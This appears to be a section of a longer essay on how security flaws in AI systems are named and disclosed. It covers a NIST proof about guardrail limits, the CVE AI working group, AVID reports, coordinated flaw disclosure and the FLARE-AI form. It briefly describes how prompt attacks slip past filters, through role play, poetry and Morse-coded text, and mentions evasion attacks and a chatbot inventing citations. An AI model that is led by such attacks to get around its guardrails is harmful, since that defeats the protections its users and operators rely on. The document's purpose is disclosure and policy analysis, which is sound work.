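In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists. According to NIST, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every hostile prompt. Guardrails are the filters and rules that decide which requests a system will accept.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev represents the guardrails as a checker, C, that returns 1 only when it receives a true statement T and a proof p of it that it can verify. The theorem says that for any checker there is a true statement T such that C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p. The argument has four steps:

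1. The set of forbidden prompts is infinite, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text to it.
2. Pick a number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n". Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Now write a program that searches through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of this statement for some x, and then outputs that x. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so for a large n the whole program is shorter than n.
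4. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n would output x, which contradicts the statement that the checker had just verified. So the checker can never verify the statement for any forbidden prompt, even where it is true.

This result is narrower than NIST's summary of it. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of computer programs, and a filter could block x without any information about the shortest program that outputs it. The four steps don't establish Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy. For example, no hostile prompt would get past a filter that refused every request, though such a filter would be useless.

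The practical conclusion may still be right for other reasons. Vassilev points out that attackers can hide a harmful request in role play, poetry or ambiguous wording, and cites tests in which prompt attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. Because real systems limit prompt length, a complete list of forbidden prompts could exist in principle, but nobody has the resources to check every possible prompt.

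Neither the paper nor the announcement discusses CVE IDs, and the proof concerns prompts to language models, not shirts and cameras. If NIST's broader conclusion is right, it supports the view that no single update will end the problem. But Vassilev also recommends adding newly discovered hostile prompts to the guardrails, because an attack that worked on the old version may fail on the new one. A CVE record is designed to describe this situation, where one version is vulnerable to a known attack and another isn't.

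Vassilev told NIST that when hackers find a vulnerability in one company's system, someone usually exploits the same weakness elsewhere soon afterwards. This gives companies a reason to share a name for the weakness. The proof doesn't help decide what the name should refer to, since Vassilev's guardrails include controls on the training data, the model, the application and the infrastructure.

### What the CVE Program has done

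The CVE Program has had an AI working group since August 2024, according to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran. The group's task is to decide which flaws in AI systems should get CVE IDs. CWE, the catalogue of weaknesses, has a related group whose stated purpose is to find and fill gaps in the catalogue's coverage of AI.

The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) record that the AI working group had 30 members by December and had prepared a survey on what was "CVE-able" in AI. One Board member wanted clear limits urgently, fearing that outside organisations would otherwise shape CVE's scope in AI. In early January 2025 the group was drafting a document on the program's position, which the Board would review before it was used to guide the CNAs.

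The survey asked members for their views and for specific cases in which they would assign an ID. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) call the results "surprisingly mixed" but give no figures. The group was still clarifying basic terms, including the difference between a model, a system, an architecture and parameters. CERT/CC's analysts had disagreed in much the same way five years earlier, so the newness of the field doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

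Zafran reports that one early suggestion from the group was to sort prompt injections by their consequences. A prompt that only gets past a filter would generally not qualify for an ID, while one that exposes personal data or reveals a hidden function could. The decision would then depend on the harm to the product's users, and no one would have to decide whether the model had worked as designed.

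In October 2025 the group presented its draft guide to AI flaws, a playbook for organisations that release AI products. The draft attributes most issues to applications, which is close to NVIDIA's view, but it doesn't rule out flaws in models. The CVE Board discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and members wanted precise guidance on how to tell a vulnerability from a weakness or an exploit. It is unclear whether the program has published it. The Board's minutes for 21 January and 19 August 2026 don't mention it.

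Meanwhile, CNAs have been assigning IDs to some AI flaws. Maugeri (2025) examined about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, a paper for AISec, a workshop on AI and security. Several AI agents sorted the records into three groups, with one agent criticizing another's work. The percentages below are Maugeri's, and the approximate counts are calculated from them.

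| Group | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related records | 1.57% | 2,010 |

Shares this small are sensitive to sorting errors. If the system had wrongly labelled just 0.5% of the ordinary records as adversarial AI, about 630 of the records in that category would be errors. The figures also don't show how many of the adversarial flaws were in a model and how many were in an application built around one. Maugeri found that disclosures with adversarial implications had increased from 2024 onward, but that some types of attack in NIST's classification were still underrepresented.

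Prompt injection shows how an ID can work when the flaw is in the application. CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, covers products that build prompts in a way that means a language model cannot separate a user's text from the developer's instructions. CIRCL's copy of the entry lists 29 CVE records, while CVELogic lists three for CWE-1039. The two trackers may count differently, but the gap fits the working group's emphasis on applications.

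One of the 29 is CVE-2026-123653, which VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, published on 6 November 2026. It affects the open-source program DeepSeek-Reasonix up to version 2.52.0. The record attributes the flaw to the function discoverDocs, rates its severity as medium (6.3 under CVSS 3.1), and recommends upgrading to version 2.53.0. As with the Apache bug, an administrator can do this without understanding language models. But the patch changes only the program's own code. According to CWE, a language model often cannot distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones, so another program that uses the same model could have the same problem and need its own ID.

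## AVID and other systems built for AI flaws

A flaw that doesn't qualify for a CVE ID can still get a public identifier elsewhere. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is an open catalogue of AI failures, including biased and unreliable answers as well as security problems. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Vulnerability Database (AVID)* (2025) gives its founding year as 2022. In *Introducing AVID v0.1*, co-founder Subho Majumdar, a machine-learning scientist, announced a first release of 13 vulnerability records and five reports. The reports were all about social bias in language models, such as gender stereotypes in how a model completed sentences. AVID now belongs to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, an American non-profit.

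### What AVID records

AVID contains reports, which each describe one concrete failure with evidence, and vulnerability records, which each describe a failure that recurs. Majumdar likened the vulnerability records to CVEs. The letter before the final number in an AVID identifier shows the kind of record, so AVID-2026-R0146 is a report and AVID-2023-V012 is a vulnerability.

Anyone can submit a failure through a web form or by proposing a change to the project's files on GitHub. Submissions follow a set format and, according to AVID's *Introduction*, are vetted and curated before they enter the database. Almost all the early contributors disliked the long form, so AVID now has a tool that drafts a report from a single web address. Other tools import CVE records and the results of automated tests.

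AVID's *Database* lists four types of report, in order of how much quantitative evidence they contain:

- **Issue:** a judgement based on one example or a handful.
- **Advisory:** a judgement based on several incidents.
- **Measurement:** a test with data and a numerical result.
- **Detection:** a measurement that crosses a critical threshold or passes a statistical test.

AVID's own classification has two views. The effect view, meant for auditors, sorts failures into security, ethics and performance. The lifecycle view, meant for developers, places them at a stage in building an AI system. The older vulnerability records go beyond security and include failures that did not need an attacker, such as a security robot that drove into a fountain and a chatbot that invented references to scientific papers.

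### One entry, field by field

AVID-2026-R1296 is a report about an SQL injection flaw in anything-llm, an open-source program for working with language models. The flaw already had a CVE ID, CVE-2023-4899. The table compares AVID (2026) with what a CVE record normally contains.

| Field | AVID-2026-R1296 | CVE records in general |
|---|---|---|
| Affected item | anything-llm, with the same group as developer and deployer | At least one named product |
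| Version | In the description only: before 0.0.1 | A required field |
| Evidence | Links to the NVD, a bug-bounty report and a code change | Links to further reports |
| Severity | 8.1 out of 10, or high | Optional, though the NVD may add a score |
| Type of flaw | CWE-89, plus AVID's labels for a security flaw at the deployment stage | Often a CWE category |
| Remedy | No separate field, but the version and code change point to an upgrade | Sometimes a recommended upgrade |
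| Who is told | No field | No field, but the finder usually tells the maker before publication |

AVID adds its own labels and a paragraph explaining why a database bug belongs in an AI catalogue. An administrator learns little from AVID that isn't in the CVE record, and the affected version is harder for a scanner to find. Another imported entry, AVID-2026-R1285, lists the developer as "n/a". For ordinary bugs, AVID is mostly useful for finding AI-related CVEs in one place.

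Reports on models themselves are closer to Spring's question. AVID-2026-R0146 describes a test that gave the language model Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 text hidden in Morse code. Like the imagined CVE-tee, the report links a particular attack to a particular released model. The report comes from Garak, a program that runs many such tests automatically.

### AVID in 2026

AVID relaunched in 2026 with 277 new reports. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar promised a new release every week or two. The year's numbering had reached 709 by mid-March and later passed 1,290, as the anything-llm entry shows.

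These totals are a poor measure of how many flaws AVID has found. The first 58 reports numbered in 2026 all repeat CVE records. Another 88 come from Garak's tests of Kimi-K2, one for each test, and 88 more from its tests of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The report titles don't give the results, so some tests may have found little wrong. If every test result got its own CVE ID, four or five models could use up the several hundred IDs a year that Spring and colleagues expected. A CVE system for models would therefore need a strict rule for grouping similar attacks.

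AVID's vulnerability records are such a grouping in principle, but AVID has stopped adding them. There are 40, none from after 2023. Majumdar explained that the community hadn't yet agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. The CVE program's AI working group had trouble with the same definitions, which suggests that working outside CVE's rules doesn't make the problem much easier.

The relaunch also narrowed AVID to general-purpose AI, such as chatbots, the generative models behind them, and the tools and agents that people build with them. An object detector such as YOLOv2 doesn't seem to fit, so the T-shirt attack would probably fall outside the current scope. AVID still keeps its older records on fooling face-recognition systems.

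Some security companies use the catalogue. VulnCheck, for example, offers it as one of its data feeds (*AI Vulnerability Database*, 2025), though this doesn't show how many customers act on it.

### Coordinated flaw disclosure

AVID publishes failures but doesn't manage the exchange between finder and developer. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, noted that AVID and similar databases lacked coordinated disclosure and gave vendors no way to contest an entry. They also found that the existing security process treated models inconsistently. Researchers had fooled the machine-learning components of security products from Proofpoint and Cylance. The Proofpoint flaw was assigned CVE-2019-20634, but the Cylance flaw got only a CERT/CC note and no CVE ID. AVID has a vulnerability record for each.

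Their proposal replaces the general definition of a vulnerability with a separate standard for each model. The vendor publishes a model card, which states what the model is for (its intent) and which problems the vendor doesn't plan to solve (its scope). A flaw is then "any unexpected model behavior that is outside of the defined intent and scope". For example, if a vendor's card promises that a malware detector will miss no more than one malicious file in ten, a single missed file wouldn't count as a flaw, but a reliable method for evading the detector could.

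A report would go through these steps:

1. The finder sends the vendor some inputs, together with the outputs that the model should not have produced.
2. The vendor checks that the examples support the report.
3. The vendor decides whether the behaviour violates the card. It can also reject the report if the examples are statistically unrepresentative.
4. If the vendor rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine the vendor's confidential data before ruling.

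Accepted reports would enter a catalogue called Common Flaws and Exposures. The system would also keep the examples and rerun them on later versions of a model, because retraining can bring an old flaw back. This would give customers evidence that a new model resists a known attack, which they did not have with Apple's Face ID fix.

The panel makes the final decision instead of the vendor, but the vendor still writes the card. In one of the proposal's sample statements, the vendor says that an image model is vulnerable to certain adversarial examples and warns against sensitive uses. If the card included that statement, a report of such an attack would be out of scope. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause, which brings a popular use into scope even if the vendor hadn't planned for it, but they don't specify how popular the use must be. A security camera maker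 who used the model against the card's advice might therefore have to wait until enough others had done the same before a report of the attack came into scope.

They planned a trial with real vendors and an independent panel at DEF CON 32, a hacker conference in 2024. The process has no legal backing, so vendors would join only if they saw a benefit.

### One report for many developers

Shayne Longpre and co-authors made a related proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), calling for better ways for outside researchers to report flaws in general-purpose AI. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets trace the paper to a workshop led by Stanford, MIT and Princeton.

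Someone who finds an attack that works on several companies' models has to locate each company's reporting channel, work out whether the flaw is in scope, and fill in a different form each time. If they tell only one developer, the others may never hear about it, since developers have little reason to help competitors.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 reporting systems and found large differences between them. OpenAI's bug-bounty form had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53. Eight of the systems coordinated with other organisations, but AVID did not. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, information that recipients said they needed to set priorities.

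The team then built a single form, also called FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts, including people from CERT/CC, CISA and AVID. It has six required fields and begins with three yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the flaw has already caused harm, and the second is whether someone could exploit it maliciously. The third identifies child sexual abuse material, which the form doesn't accept because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

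FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. The finder can download it or send it simultaneously to chosen developers, databases and government agencies. This makes it easier to get a report to the developer, but a recipient can still ignore it. Longpre and colleagues had user feedback on early versions but no evidence yet that the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

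FLARE-AI also leaves existing numbering systems in place, and its reports are compatible with CVE for traditional security vulnerabilities and with AVID for flaws specific to AI. This assigns model flaws to AVID, whereas Spring and colleagues had considered bringing them into CVE.

### SEI and Congress

Spring's former colleagues at SEI have mostly adapted the existing disclosure process. In March 2024, *CVD for AI/ML* (ahouseholder, 2024), apparently posted by Spring's co-author Allen Householder, proposed adding AI to CERT/CC's disclosure guidance and building on the 2020 paper. The same user later suggested using material from a new SEI white paper, *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems* (2024).

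SEI decided in 2023 that AI needed its own response team. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024) describes two of its leaders presenting their early experience that year. One of them, Lauren McIlvenny, later co-wrote the FLARE-AI paper. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* lists SEI among the organisations that can receive FLARE-AI reports, and compares the system to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses for ordinary software vulnerabilities. SEI has thus kept its role as coordinator while accepting a wider range of flaws.

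In May 2024, Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The bill gave CISA 180 days to begin updating the CVE program to cover AI security vulnerabilities "to the greatest extent practicable". It also required CISA to identify any characteristics that made CVE unsuitable and develop a separate process for those vulnerabilities. A summary from Senator Mark Warner (2024) presents the update and the separate process as alternatives, but the bill required both.

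The bill's definition of an AI security vulnerability included evasion attacks, a term that covers adversarial examples such as the T-shirt, so it would have made Spring's own agency answer the question he had raised in 2020. Safety incidents without an attacker would have gone into a separate, voluntary database at NIST. The bill never became law, and the entry *Secure A.I. Act* in AGORA, a catalogue of AI legislation, marks a measure of the same name as defunct. The CVE program set up its AI working group that August without waiting for Congress.

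### Extending CVE or running a second system

The 2020 paper by Spring and colleagues predates AVID, so any comparison between the two is inferred from the paper's arguments. It covers security but not fairness or similar qualities. A biased hiring model may need a public record, but patching deadlines and attack-complexity scores don't suit it. AVID and CVE can complement each other on such flaws, and they compete only over security flaws in models.

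For flaws that can get a CVE ID, the great advantage of having one is that scanners and government deadlines already refer to CVE IDs. An AVID number doesn't trigger scanner checks or deadlines, and when an AVID entry repeats a CVE, any obligations come from the CVE. Neither number obliges a developer to repair anything. Coordinated flaw disclosure comes closest to doing so, because its panel could overrule a vendor's rejection, but only if the vendor had agreed to take part.

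A second system also takes time to become useful. Cattell and colleagues point out that the shared product names, weakness categories and severity scores used with CVE became formal only in the mid-2000s, years after the program began. AVID can borrow some of these, as its anything-llm entry does, but it then has to update its copy whenever someone corrects the CVE's severity or affected versions.

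Putting everything into CVE would also lengthen NIST's backlog. NIST already can't analyse every record promptly, and each new language model would add hundreds of test results. AVID can accept such results as evidence without requiring administrators to act on each one. CVE IDs could then go to the few attacks that threaten a known product and that its owners can address.

Spring and colleagues hoped a CVE ID would make researchers and security staff learn each other's ways of working. AVID's new *Taxonomy Library* instead lets each group classify the same record in its own terms, with severity scores for a security team and development stages for an engineer. Both groups have less to learn this way, but they could share a database for years without agreeing on which flaws need attention first.
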